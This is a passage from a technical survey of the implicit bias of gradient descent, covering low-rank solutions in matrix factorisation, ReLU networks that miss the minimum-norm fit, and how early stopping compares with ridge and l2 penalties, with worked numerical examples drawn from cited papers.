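With three or more layers, the initialisation need not be so small. After the first round, the unwanted singular values are of order α, compared with α^(1−μ₂/μ₁) for two layers, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of −∇f(0). Adding layers beyond the third improves this little further. In this problem, depth therefore helps gradient descent find low-rank solutions at practical initialisation scales, and the parameter norm doesn't explain why.

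### Whether gradient descent minimises rank

Razin and Cohen proposed that it is more useful to describe the implicit bias as minimising rank than as minimising a norm, and experiments by Arora and colleagues support this. Razin and Cohen also trained factorisations of tensors, arrays with more than two indices, which correspond to a certain kind of nonlinear network. Training again tended to find solutions of low tensor rank.

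Gradient descent can't always find the lowest-rank matrix that fits, since doing so is computationally hard in the worst case. Razin and Cohen themselves describe gradient descent as searching for low rank locally. The greedy algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest rank either, because an early choice of direction can make it use more columns than necessary.

The minimum-rank description also fails on very simple problems. Suppose that the only known entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are W₁₁ = 4 and W₂₂ = 1. The first row of A and the first column of B determine W₁₁, the second row and column determine W₂₂, and the two pairs train independently. From a tiny random start, each pair lines up along its own random direction. The missing entries both end at 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The matrix has rank 1 only if c is 1 or −1, which practically never happens.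 Its nuclear norm is 5, the minimum possible, whatever c is. The greedy algorithm would always end at c = 0, so it doesn't describe this run either.

Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) found in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* that this distinction accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. They call the known entries connected if you can get from any one to any other by moving between known entries in the same row or column. In the table, a dot marks a missing entry of a 3-by-3 matrix.

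| Known entries, by row | Connected | Smallest nuclear norm | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ·), (3, ·, ·), (·, ·, 5) | No | No | No |
| (1, 2, ·), (3, 4, ·), (·, ·, 5) | No, but each block is complete | Yes | No |
| (1, 2, ·), (3, 4, ·), (6, ·, 5) | Yes | No | Yes |

In experiments on every pattern of known entries in a 3-by-3 matrix, training from a small initialisation found the lowest rank for the connected patterns but not for the disconnected ones. For disconnected patterns made of complete blocks, training provably finds the smallest nuclear norm, under conditions close to those of the experiments. Convergence to the lowest rank is proved only under a condition on the training path, which cannot be checked from the data alone. The initialisation scale also matters. On a 4-by-4 matrix with one missing entry, larger initialisations almost always led to rank 4, although a rank-3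 fit existed.

Zhao (2026) treats the nuclear-norm conjecture as false in general and low-rank recovery as established only under conditions such as restricted isometry. Chou and colleagues simulated the recovery of 20-by-20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 degrees of freedom. Three- and four-layer networks recovered the matrix from almost the fewest measurements possible, while two-layer networks needed noticeably more. Why deeper products need so few measurements is still unexplained. The proofs for two layers require a number of measurements that grows with the square of the rank, and it isn't known whether that many are necessary.

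Other recent work treats low rank as a stage of training that ends if the run continues. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, study a fully known target, which gradient descent eventually fits at full rank. For two layers, they derive how far apart the target's eigenvalues must be for the learned matrix to have, during some interval of training, about the same effective rank (nuclear norm divided by largest singular value) as the target's best rank-L approximation. They also prove that a small perturbation of the target shifts this interval without removing it. In the example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the interval runs from t = 2.3 to t = 6.9. With eigenvalues 1.1 and 1, it would run from about 6.3 to 6.9, which leaves hardly any time at rank 1.

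## ReLU networks under squared loss: no exact norm, often an approximate one

In matrix factorisation, the minimum-norm account fails because the directions of the layers change during training. With a ReLU, it fails even for a single neuron, max(0, w·x), that starts from w = 0. The proof for strictly monotonic activations doesn't apply because any w with w·x ≤ 0 fits a target of 0. An example with this target can change the weights early in training and then stop contributing to the gradient, and nothing later reverses that change.

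### Three data points

Vardi and Shamir constructed a dataset on which this happens. It has three inputs, one of which depends on an adjustable number γ ≥ 0:

- (3, −1, 0) with target 16
- (4, 2, 0) with target 18
- (0, γ, γ) with target 0

The targets 16 and 18 force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. For γ > 0, the target 0 then only requires w₃ ≤ 1, so the perfect fits are (5, −1, s) for every s ≤ 1. Of these, (5, −1, 0) has the smallest norm, √26 ≈ 5.10.

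At w = 0 the weights first move in the direction 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises at first, although it has to end at −1. While w₂ is positive, the neuron's output on (0, γ, γ) is above its target of 0, and the gradient from this example lowers w₂ and w₃ together. Later w₂ falls, w₂ + w₃ reaches zero, and the example stops contributing to the gradient. The other two inputs have third coordinate 0, so w₃ then stays at its negative value. With a linear neuron, (0, γ, γ) would keep contributing to the gradient and the weights would end at (5, −1, 1), the only weights that satisfy all three equations.

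| γ | Final w₃ | Norm above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 | less than 0.004% |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 | about 0.02% |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 | about 0.09% |

The excess is tiny and hardly grows with γ. As γ → ∞, w₃ tends to about −0.23, which makes the norm of the weights 0.1% larger than the minimum. The example therefore disproves the exact claim but is consistent with the approximate one.

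The result depends on taking the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to be positive, as Vardi and Shamir do. Most software uses 0 instead, and then a neuron that starts at exactly w = 0 never moves.

### Why no other function of the weights works either

Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow does not minimise any other informative function R(w) either, such as a slightly distorted norm. If the end point of gradient flow from zero minimised R among the perfect fits on every dataset where the run reaches zero loss, R would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0, so all nonzero fits would have the same value of R.

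The proof compares two of the datasets above, γ = 0 and γ = 5. Every point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits both, but gradient flow ends at s = 0 on one and at s ≈ −0.21 on the other. Both end points must minimise R over the same set of fits, so R has the same value at both and no smaller value at any other s ≤ 0.

Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and multiplying the targets by a positive number multiplies the end point by the same number, so the comparison applies to every nonzero w in three dimensions. R doesn't change when we move from w at a right angle to w by about 4% of its length. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point by such moves, so R is the same at both. A chain of nearby vectors connects any two vectors of equal length, so R depends only on the length of w.

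Each move also makes the vector about 0.08% longer, so about 800 moves double its length without changing R. Since R never decreases as the length grows, it must be the same at every length. Adding zero coordinates to the inputs extends the result to more than three dimensions.

Razin and Cohen ruled out norms for matrix factorisation, using runs whose weights diverge. The theorem for a ReLU neuron rules out every function of the weights, using runs that converge to finite weights. It allows a function that also depends on the data, but only a simple one would be informative, because a function equal to 0 at the point gradient flow reaches and 1 elsewhere always works and explains nothing.

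### At most twice the minimum

An approximate statement survives. Let w* be the perfect fit with the smallest norm, and suppose that gradient flow from zero converges to a perfect fit. The squared distance from w to w* changes at the rate

d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)) σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ).

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ) and w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ never have opposite signs, and σ′ is never negative. The right side is therefore at most zero, and w never moves away from w*. The run starts at a distance ‖w*‖ from w*, so it also ends within that distance, and the triangle inequality gives

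‖w(∞)‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖.

This is the argument behind Shamir's factor of 2 for logistic loss, except that it uses the monotonicity of the activation instead of the convexity of the loss. For a nonzero start, the same proof shows that the distance travelled is at most twice the distance from the start to the nearest parameters that fit the data.

The factor is smaller on datasets like the one above, where w* is a weighted sum of the two inputs with positive targets. Every perfect fit gives each of those inputs the same score as w* does, so w(∞) − w* is perpendicular to w*. The length of w(∞) − w* is at most ‖w*‖, so the norm of w(∞) is at most √2 times the minimum, or about 41% above it. The measured excess of 0.1% is far below this bound.

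### One hidden neuron: only balance

A network with one hidden neuron, v·max(0, w·x), adds a trainable output weight. Let D be the sum of the inputs on which the neuron is active, each multiplied by the amount by which the network's output falls short of the target. Gradient flow then follows

dv/dt = D·w and dw/dt = vD,

so v² and ‖w‖² both change at the rate 2v(D·w), and their difference never changes. Starting from w = 0 and a small v = ε gives v² = ‖w‖² + ε² at all times. As ε goes to 0, the two layers end up with equal norms. This property is called balancedness, and in a wider ReLU network it holds for each hidden neuron separately.

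Balance minimises the ℓ2 norm only among parameter settings that compute the same function, as in the earlier example with (v, w) = (1, 4) and (2, 2). So a run from a tiny initialisation ends with the smallest-norm parameters for the function it has learned, but another function that fits the data might have parameters with a smaller norm.

Vardi and Shamir get the same negative answer to that question as for the single neuron. If gradient flow always minimised some function of (w, v) in the limit of small ε, this function would have to be constant over all nonzero balanced parameters. The proof here rests partly on an experiment. They ran gradient descent on the three-point data with steps of 10⁻⁵, from values of ε between 1 and 10⁻⁵, until the loss was below 10⁻¹⁵. For γ = 5, the third entry of vw appeared to settle at a negative value as ε shrank. They assume that it does, and the rest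 of the proof goes as before.

A function that described the bias of every two-layer ReLU network would also have to describe the one-neuron case, so it could not be a norm or a measure of sparsity. This does not rule out exact results on particular kinds of data.

### Orthogonal inputs: the exact minimum, given enough neurons

The most complete results of this kind are for orthogonal inputs. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) studied networks of the form Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) on orthogonal inputs of length 1. The hidden weight vectors wⱼ start in random directions at a small scale α. Each output weight aⱼ starts with a random sign and an absolute value equal to the norm of wⱼ, so the layers are balanced.

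The minimum norm has a simple formula on such data. Take ½‖θ‖² as the cost of a network. A balanced neuron that fits a set of examples and outputs 0 on the others costs the square root of the sum of their squared labels. To fit the labels 3 and 4, one neuron costs √(9 + 16) = 5, while two neurons that fit one label each cost 3 + 4 = 7. The cheapest network therefore uses one neuron for all the positive labels and another, with a negative output weight, for all the negative ones:

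minimum of ½‖θ‖² = √(sum of y² over positive labels) + √(sum of y² over negative labels).

Boursier and his coauthors prove that gradient flow reaches zero loss if α is small enough, and that its end point tends to a fit of exactly this cost as α goes to 0. Apart from mild conditions on the labels, the theorem requires only that, at initialization, at least one neuron with a positive output weight is active on every positively labelled example, and at least one with a negative output weight is active on every negatively labelled example.

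Orthogonal inputs make training tractable to analyze because the score wⱼ·xᵢ changes only through example i, and only while neuron j is active on it. A neuron that starts inactive on an example therefore stays inactive on it.

While all the neurons are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and each neuron turns toward a weighted sum of the inputs it can help to fit before it grows noticeably. Neurons that are active on every input with a positive label grow faster than other neurons with a positive output weight, and together they fit these labels at once. Neurons with a negative output weight fit the negative labels in the same way, before or after the positive ones depending on the size of the labels. Between these two stages the loss stays almost flat, because the parameters are near a saddle point and the gradient is nearly zero.

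Their illustration uses two one-dimensional training examples, with target −1 at −0.5 and target 1 at 2. A constant second coordinate of 1 serves as the bias and makes the inputs orthogonal. The trained network of 60 neurons computed a function with two kinks, although a straight line also fits both points. The line needs two opposite neurons and has a larger minimum parameter norm. Adjusted for the lengths of the inputs, the formula gives half the squared norm as about 1.34 for the kinked function and 2 for the line.

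This theorem requires an extremely small initialization, since the permitted α shrinks exponentially with the number of examples n. In experiments, larger values of α also seemed to lead to the minimum-norm fit.

The condition on the neurons is more restrictive. A random neuron is active on each input with probability one half, independently for orthogonal inputs. With 64 examples, half of them positive, the chance that a neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all 32 positive examples is 1 in 2³³, or about 1 in 8.6 billion. So the width has to grow exponentially with n. According to the 2022 paper, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

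A later paper turns this remark into a probability. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, proved that a network of m neurons misses the minimum with probability at least

1 − m·2^(−n*),

where n* is the number of positive or of negative labels, whichever is larger. For the 64 examples above and a million neurons, this probability is above 99.97%. It doesn't depend on the scale of the start, only on the directions of the hidden weights being uniformly random.

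The proof is for gradient flow with a small ℓ2 penalty on the parameters, but the same obstacle exists without the penalty. The fraction of activation patterns compatible with a minimum-norm fit is still at most m·2^(−n*), and training on orthogonal data cannot activate a neuron on an example where it starts inactive. Since n* lies between n/2 and n, the guarantee of failure ends at a width between 2^(n/2) and 2^n.

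Such widths are a feature of high-dimensional data. In d dimensions, the number of ways in which a neuron can be active or inactive on n inputs, counting the sign of its output weight, is at most

4·(C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. For 64 inputs this is 256 in two dimensions and 2⁶⁵ in 64 dimensions. The 2025 paper proves that once the width exceeds this number by a logarithmic factor, almost all activation patterns of the whole network are compatible with a minimum-norm fit. Its experiments on random data found that few patterns are compatible below this width. These are counts of patterns, and they do not show which one a training run ends in.

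### Narrower networks: each neuron fits about half of what is left

A solution that misses the minimum norm may still be close to it. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) work out how close in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, for networks whose width can be as small as a multiple of log n. They prove that as α goes to 0, training becomes a sequence of jumps. At each jump, one neuron grows from practically zero to its final size and fits every example that it is active on, that has a label of the right sign, and that earlier neurons have not already fitted.

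The order of the jumps depends on how fast the neurons grow. A tiny neuron grows exponentially, at a rate of 1/n times the square root of the sum of squared labels over the examples it could still fit. For example, suppose there are four orthogonal inputs with label 1 and two neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A is active on examples 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B on examples 3 and 4. The unit of time is ln(1/α).

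1. A grows at the rate √3/4 = 0.433 and B at √2/4 = 0.354. A reaches full size at time 1/0.433 = 2.31 and fits examples 1, 2 and 3.
2. By then B has covered 82% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Only example 4 is left for it, so its rate drops to 0.25, and it fits example 4 at time 3.04.

The final cost is √3 + 1 ≈ 2.73, while the minimum is √4 = 2. The 2022 theorem requires a neuron that is active on all four examples, which this network lacks. Such a neuron would grow at the rate 0.5, finish at time 2 and give the minimum.

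A random neuron is active on about half of any given set of examples. So the first neuron to grow fits about half of the examples of its sign, the next about half of the remainder, and so on for about log₂ n rounds. With 64 examples that all have label 1, the minimum cost is √64 = 8. Successive halving gives groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, with a total cost of

√32 + √16 + √8 + √4 + √2 + 1 + 1 ≈ 17.9.

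That is 2.2 times the minimum squared norm, so the parameter norm is 1.5 times its minimum. As n grows, the ratio of the squared norms approaches 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4 because the terms shrink geometrically. The narrow network's squared parameter norm therefore grows like √n, as the minimum does.

The theorem of Town and colleagues makes this precise with a looser constant. With high probability,

½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋)·max|yᵢ|,

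where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. The difficulty in the proof is that the order in which neurons grow depends on the data, so one can't treat each new neuron as a fresh random draw. Town and colleagues bound the cost for every possible order at once.

This requires log m to be much smaller than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, where n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. For a million examples of each sign, that expression is about 0.4. So the theorem describes how the norm scales for enormous n, and the evidence for realistic sizes comes from experiments. In those experiments, Town and colleagues increased n, using just enough neurons to fit the data (47 for 64 examples). The squared norm grew in proportion to √n and stayed a constant factor above the minimum.

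The bound covers every order in which the neurons could grow, so it can't show how the norm changes with width. The actual order should help, because the neuron that can fit the most grows first. In a network of 47 neurons, about 24 have positive output weights, and the best of these is typically active on about 40 of 64 examples, rather than 32. In an experiment by Town and colleagues with 32 examples, the squared norm fell toward the minimum as the network got wider.

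With PyTorch's default initialisation, by contrast, the squared norm kept growing with the width. The hidden weights alone start with a squared norm of about m/3, which soon exceeds the minimum for 32 examples as the width m grows. The near-minimum norm therefore depends on starting from very small weights. The demonstration run with 64 examples started from a scale of e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), and Town and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the scale separately to avoid numerical problems.

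### Random inputs in many dimensions

Real inputs are never exactly orthogonal, but independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed this case for gradient descent with finite steps. They consider a single ReLU neuron and the difference of two ReLU neurons, and train only the hidden weights.

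Let Λ be the sum of the variances of all input features, which for inputs with mean zero is the expected squared length of an input. With high probability, the distance between the positive neuron's final weights w(∞) and its weights w* in the minimum-norm solution lies between two constant multiples of

√(n₋/Λ),

where n₋ is the number of negative labels. The constants depend on the smallest and largest label sizes. For the subtracted neuron, n₊ takes the place of n₋. Because there is a lower bound as well as an upper one, the pair of neurons never reaches the exact minimum under these assumptions.

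The assumptions are strong:

- The sizes of the labels lie between two positive bounds.
- The dimension is at least of order n², if all the features have equal variance. With 1,000 examples that means more than a million features.
- Every neuron starts out active on every example, with small outputs.
- The step size lies within a constant factor of 1/Λ.

Lai and colleagues need the neurons to start active. They show that a single neuron that starts inactive on a positively labelled example can stay inactive on it, and training then ends at a local minimum that doesn't fit the data.

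The distance √(n₋/Λ) between w(∞) and w* goes to zero as the dimension grows, but ‖w*‖ shrinks at the same rate. For nearly orthogonal inputs of squared length Λ, ‖w*‖ ≈ √(S/Λ), where S is the sum of the squared positive labels. If positive and negative labels are about equally common and similar in size, the distance remains a roughly fixed fraction of ‖w*‖ in any dimension.

An example with two inputs shows where the gap comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be orthogonal with squared length Λ, and let their labels be 1 and −1. A single positive neuron can't output −1, so its best fit is 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, and the minimum-norm weights that achieve this are x₁/Λ. Suppose training starts from very small weights that make the neuron active on both inputs, with step size 1/(2Λ). The first step takes the weights to about (x₁ − x₂)/(2Λ), where the score on x₂ is about −½. The neuron is now inactive on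 x₂, so training continues on x₁ alone and ends at about (x₁ − ½x₂)/Λ.

The norm is 12% above the minimum for every Λ. The term −½x₂ appears because the first step carries the score on x₂ past zero. This term would shrink with smaller steps, and under gradient flow the score would stop at zero and the end point would be x₁/Λ. So on nearly orthogonal data, the gap that Lai and colleagues measure seems to come mainly from the finite step size, which their theorem does not allow to be arbitrarily small. In the three-point example, the gap exists even for infinitely small steps.

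### Correlated inputs: fewer directions, slightly more norm

When the inputs point in similar directions, starting from small weights can prevent a network of any width from reaching the minimum norm. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) study labels generated by a single ReLU neuron and inputs positively correlated with that neuron. They prove that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches zero loss and favours hidden weights of the lowest rank, meaning the fewest independent directions. In this setting, the lowest-rank fit can differ from the minimum-norm fit.

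The 2025 paper by Boursier and colleagues builds on this with a family of examples. In three dimensions the inputs lie close to (1, 0, 0), (8/9, −4/9, 1/9) and (8/9, 4/9, 1/9), and the teacher has the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6). A single hidden neuron that copies the teacher costs ½‖θ‖² = 1. For inputs exactly at these three points, one can do better with three neurons:

- a main neuron with combined weights aw = (0.8, 0, 0.444);
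- two small neurons of size 0.038, one along (0, 4, 1) and the other along (0, −4, 1).

Each small neuron is active on only one of the three inputs, and together they replace part of the main neuron's third weight. The objective totals 0.991, the minimum over all two-layer ReLU networks.

Gradient flow from a small start doesn't find the lower-norm network. All the neurons that remain active line up in one direction before they grow, and the network ends up computing a single ReLU neuron. Boursier and colleagues prove that this happens for every width m ≥ 2 with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, even with a small ℓ2 penalty on the parameters. In the three-dimensional example, the resulting network's squared norm is about 1% larger than the lower-norm network's, but its active neurons share one direction instead of three.

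They also trained networks of 100 neurons on five-dimensional data of this kind. A smaller initialization gave a lower effective rank but a larger parameter norm. A small initialization thus moves the solution away from the minimum norm on these correlated inputs, even though the exact minimum-norm result for orthogonal data depends on one.

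## Stopping early and penalising the norm: how close gradient descent comes to an ℓ2 penalty

On matrix factorisation and ReLU networks, gradient descent can fail to find the fit with the smallest norm. Globally minimising the loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² does lead to that fit as λ shrinks to zero. The penalised solution is therefore a useful benchmark for gradient descent, both at the end of training and when training stops early.

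### Why a vanishing penalty selects the minimum norm

Let θ* be the minimum-norm zero-loss solution, and let θ_λ be a global minimiser of L(θ) + λ‖θ‖². Since θ_λ does at least as well as θ*, and L(θ*) = 0,

L(θ_λ) + λ‖θ_λ‖² ≤ λ‖θ*‖².

The loss is never negative, so the inequality L(θ_λ) + λ‖θ_λ‖² ≤ λ‖θ*‖² gives ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖ for every λ > 0. It also gives L(θ_λ) ≤ λ‖θ*‖², which goes to zero with λ. If the loss is continuous, every limit of θ_λ as λ → 0 is therefore a perfect fit with norm at most ‖θ*‖. Since ‖θ*‖ is the minimum norm of any perfect fit, the limit has exactly that norm.

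This argument uses neither linearity nor convexity, so it also applies to the models on which gradient descent does not find the minimum-norm solution. In the 4-by-4 matrix problem of Li and colleagues, for example, the penalised solution tends to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, but gradient flow from a tiny initialisation does not.

A similar argument works for a classifier that is homogeneous of degree D and can separate the data, under the exponential loss. Let γ* be the largest margin of any θ of norm 1. Suppose that θ_λ has norm ρ and normalised margin γ. Its loss is at least e^(−γρ^D). Rescaling the best unit vector to norm ρ costs the same penalty and gives a loss of at most n·e^(−γ*ρ^D). Since θ_λ is a global minimiser, its loss can't be larger than this, so

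γ ≥ γ* − (ln n)/ρ^D.

As λ goes to 0, the loss goes to 0 and ρ goes to infinity, so γ tends to γ*. The penalised solution therefore approaches the global maximum margin, whereas the theorem for gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point.

Gradient descent does solve the penalised problem in linear regression, but slowly. In the two-weight example started from (3, 0), the loss doesn't change the component (2.4, −1.2), and a penalty shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.001, it falls to 1% of its starting size only at t ≈ 2,300. But for ReLU networks with orthogonal inputs, Boursier and colleagues showed that gradient flow with a small penalty almost certainly fails to reach the global minimum unless the width is exponential in the number of examples.

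Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, describe a nonlinear model in which gradient flow can reach the global minimum of the ℓ2-penalised loss. The networks have quadratic activations, so the output depends on the weight matrix W only through WWᵀ, and the ℓ2 penalty is the nuclear norm of WWᵀ. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d². Gradient flow reaches the global minimum when the width exceeds a threshold smaller than d.

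The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions from statistical physics, which simulations support. As the penalty goes to zero, it also gives an exact threshold for recovering the network that produced the labels. For training without a penalty, Martin and colleagues only conjecture a threshold.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

In linear regression, the comparison between stopping and penalising can be made exact. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare gradient flow from zero on (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² with ridge regression, which minimises (1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖². Take an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue s, which measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. If b̂ is the fully fitted component of the weights in this direction, gradient flow gives

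db/dt = s(b̂ − b), so b = (1 − e^(−ts)) b̂,

while ridge regression gives b = b̂·s/(s + λ). Both fit strong directions more than weak ones, and both leave directions orthogonal to the data at zero. Ali and colleagues match the two by setting λ = 1/t. The table uses t = 10 and λ = 0.1.

| Strength s | Share fitted by gradient flow | Share fitted by ridge | Penalty equivalent to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
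| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0995 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| 0.18 | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.000045 |

The last column comes from the exact result that gradient flow stopped at time t solves a penalised problem in which the direction with strength s has its own penalty coefficient, s/(e^(ts) − 1). This coefficient is about 1/t in weak directions, as in ridge regression, but close to zero in strong ones. So stopping early amounts to a quadratic penalty, but the penalty depends on the data and is not a multiple of ‖w‖².

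A different choice of λ wouldn't remove the difference. Suppose there are two directions, with strengths 1 and 0.1. By the time gradient flow has fitted 90% of the strong direction, it has fitted 21% of the weak one. Ridge regression with the λ that fits 90% of the strong direction fits 47% of the weak one.

For their risk bound, Ali and colleagues assume that the targets are Xβ₀ plus noise of constant variance, and put no conditions on X. The risk is the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true weights β₀. For every t and β₀, the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The proof compares the two methods in each direction. Gradient flow leaves a share e^(−ts) of the true weight unfitted, which is never more than ridge's 1/(1 + ts). It fits more of the noise, but its fitted share is at most 1.2985 times ridge's,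 and squaring that ratio gives the bound of 1.6862.

The same bound holds for the error in predicting the noiseless targets on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true weights drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction. In that setting, when both methods are tuned optimally, gradient flow's average error is between 1 and 1.2147 times ridge's.

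In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio of the two risks was at most 1.2164 along the whole path, and the lowest risks on the two paths differed by 0.4%. When Ali and colleagues matched the paths by the ℓ2 norm of the weights instead of by λ = 1/t, the risks differed by at most 0.5%. They don't explain why this agreement is closer.

### When gradient descent predicts better than ridge

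True weights with no preferred direction are the case that suits ridge regression best. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, drop this restriction and study the excess risk on new inputs, which is the expected squared error beyond that of the best linear predictor. They assume that

- the inputs, once rescaled to have identity covariance, have independent entries with light tails;
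- the noise has mean zero and a variance of constant order;
- the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of the noise variance;
- the true weights satisfy a symmetry condition, which Wu and colleagues regard as technical.

Under these conditions, for every ridge penalty λ ≥ 0 there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge, with high probability. The constant doesn't depend on the number of examples or weights, but it can be larger than 1.69.

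In the other direction, no constant factor bounds the excess risk of ridge regression by that of optimally stopped gradient descent. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue of the input covariance decays as i^(−a), with a > 1, and let r measure how strongly the true weights concentrate on the directions with large eigenvalues. Optimally stopped gradient descent has an excess risk of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), and no method has a better rate over the whole class of such problems. Ridge regression achieves the same rate for r ≤ 1. For r > 1, its excess risk on some problems is at least of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)), even with the best λ. With a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are about −0.92 for gradient descent and −0.8 for ridge.

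The table shows why. Ridge needs a sizeable λ to suppress noise in weak directions, and that λ also removes 9% of the signal at s = 1, where gradient flow has lost almost none. When most of the signal lies in strong directions, this difference matters more as n grows.

Gradient descent can do worse than SGD that uses each example only once. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with one useful input feature of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² − 1 useless features whose variances add up to about 1. The true weight on the useful feature is n^0.45, so the signal has variance 1. At every stopping time, gradient descent's excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2), while SGD's is of order (log n)/n.

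This happens even without label noise, when training to convergence gives the minimum-norm fit. The useless features give each example a direction that it barely shares with the others, and the fit uses these directions to match part of every label. The weight on the useful feature therefore reaches only n^0.1/(1 + n^0.1) of its true value. For a million examples that is 80%, which leaves an excess risk of 0.04.

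SGD has this advantage only on enormous datasets, though. With the step sizes in the theorem, its excess risk contains a term of about exp(−n^0.1/ln n), because the useful weight grows slowly. This term is 0.75 at a million examples and falls below the risk of gradient descent only at around n = 10³⁰. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor when the eigenvalues decay fast and without such a long flat tail, as in the power-law problems.

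They compare gradient descent only with ridge penalties λ ≥ 0. In some high-dimensional problems with little noise, the best λ is negative, and it is an open question whether gradient descent still matches ridge regression there. They conjecture that it does if the step size is large enough to make the weights oscillate.

### Logistic regression: the limit is worse than the path

The stopping time matters much more for logistic regression on noisy data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs x with random labels. The probability of each label is a logistic function of the score w*·x, where w* is the vector of true weights. The score has bounded variance, so even the best classifier mislabels a constant fraction of inputs. But if the inputs vary in at least n directions, the training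 data are still separable and the max-margin theorem applies.

For every problem of this kind, gradient descent from zero has a stopping time at which the excess logistic risk goes to zero as n grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If w* has a finite norm, a suitable time is when the training loss first falls to that of w*. With noisy labels, the training loss of w* is far from zero, so training stops long before the max-margin direction matters.

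Finding this stopping time requires knowing w*, so the theorem describes what perfect tuning could achieve. In practice one would choose the time using validation data.

If training continues forever, the logistic risk on new data goes to infinity because the model becomes increasingly overconfident, as Soudry and colleagues described. The error of the predicted probabilities also stays above a positive constant.

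Rescaling the weights would remove the overconfidence without changing the predicted classes, so Wu and colleagues also bound the classification error. Their lower bound applies to every classifier that gets all the training examples right, including the max-margin one. It requires that only a few of the independent input directions affect the label and that the total number of directions is of order n ln n. With high probability, the classification error then exceeds the smallest possible one by at least order

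1/√(ln n).

Halving this quantity takes n⁴ examples instead of n, so an excess error of ε requires a number of examples exponential in 1/ε². Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many under weak conditions. The number of directions grows with n in this result, so it describes a family of increasingly large problems rather than a fixed problem with more data. Wu and colleagues also cite work that finds high-dimensional problems on which the max-margin classifier predicts well despite noise.

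### How far apart the two paths can be

Early stopping and an ℓ2 penalty also lead to similar weights, for a reason that applies to every smooth convex loss. Suppose that gradient descent starts at zero with a small enough step size η, and let λ = 1/(ηt) after t steps. Then for every vector u,

L(wₜ) + (λ/2)‖wₜ − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

If u is the perfect fit of smallest norm, then ‖wₜ‖ ≤ 2‖u‖, with the same factor of 2 as for logistic loss and for a single ReLU neuron. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the inequality behind this bound with the corresponding one for a penalised minimiser, which has ‖θ_λ‖² in place of ‖wₜ − u‖². Because of this difference, the norm of the penalised solution never exceeds ‖u‖, while the general bound for gradient descent allows up to 2‖u‖.

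Wu and colleagues use the inequality to compare wₜ directly with u_λ, the minimiser of L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖². Because the penalised loss is strongly convex,

L(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² + (λ/2)‖wₜ − u_λ‖² ≤ L(wₜ) + (λ/2)‖wₜ‖².

Adding this to the first inequality with u = u_λ cancels the losses and leaves

‖wₜ − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖wₜ‖/√2.

At every stopping time, the angle between the two weight vectors is therefore at most 45°, and ‖wₜ‖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times ‖u_λ‖. These bounds are loose, but the distance between the vectors is not small in general, because on some convex problems the two paths end at different points.

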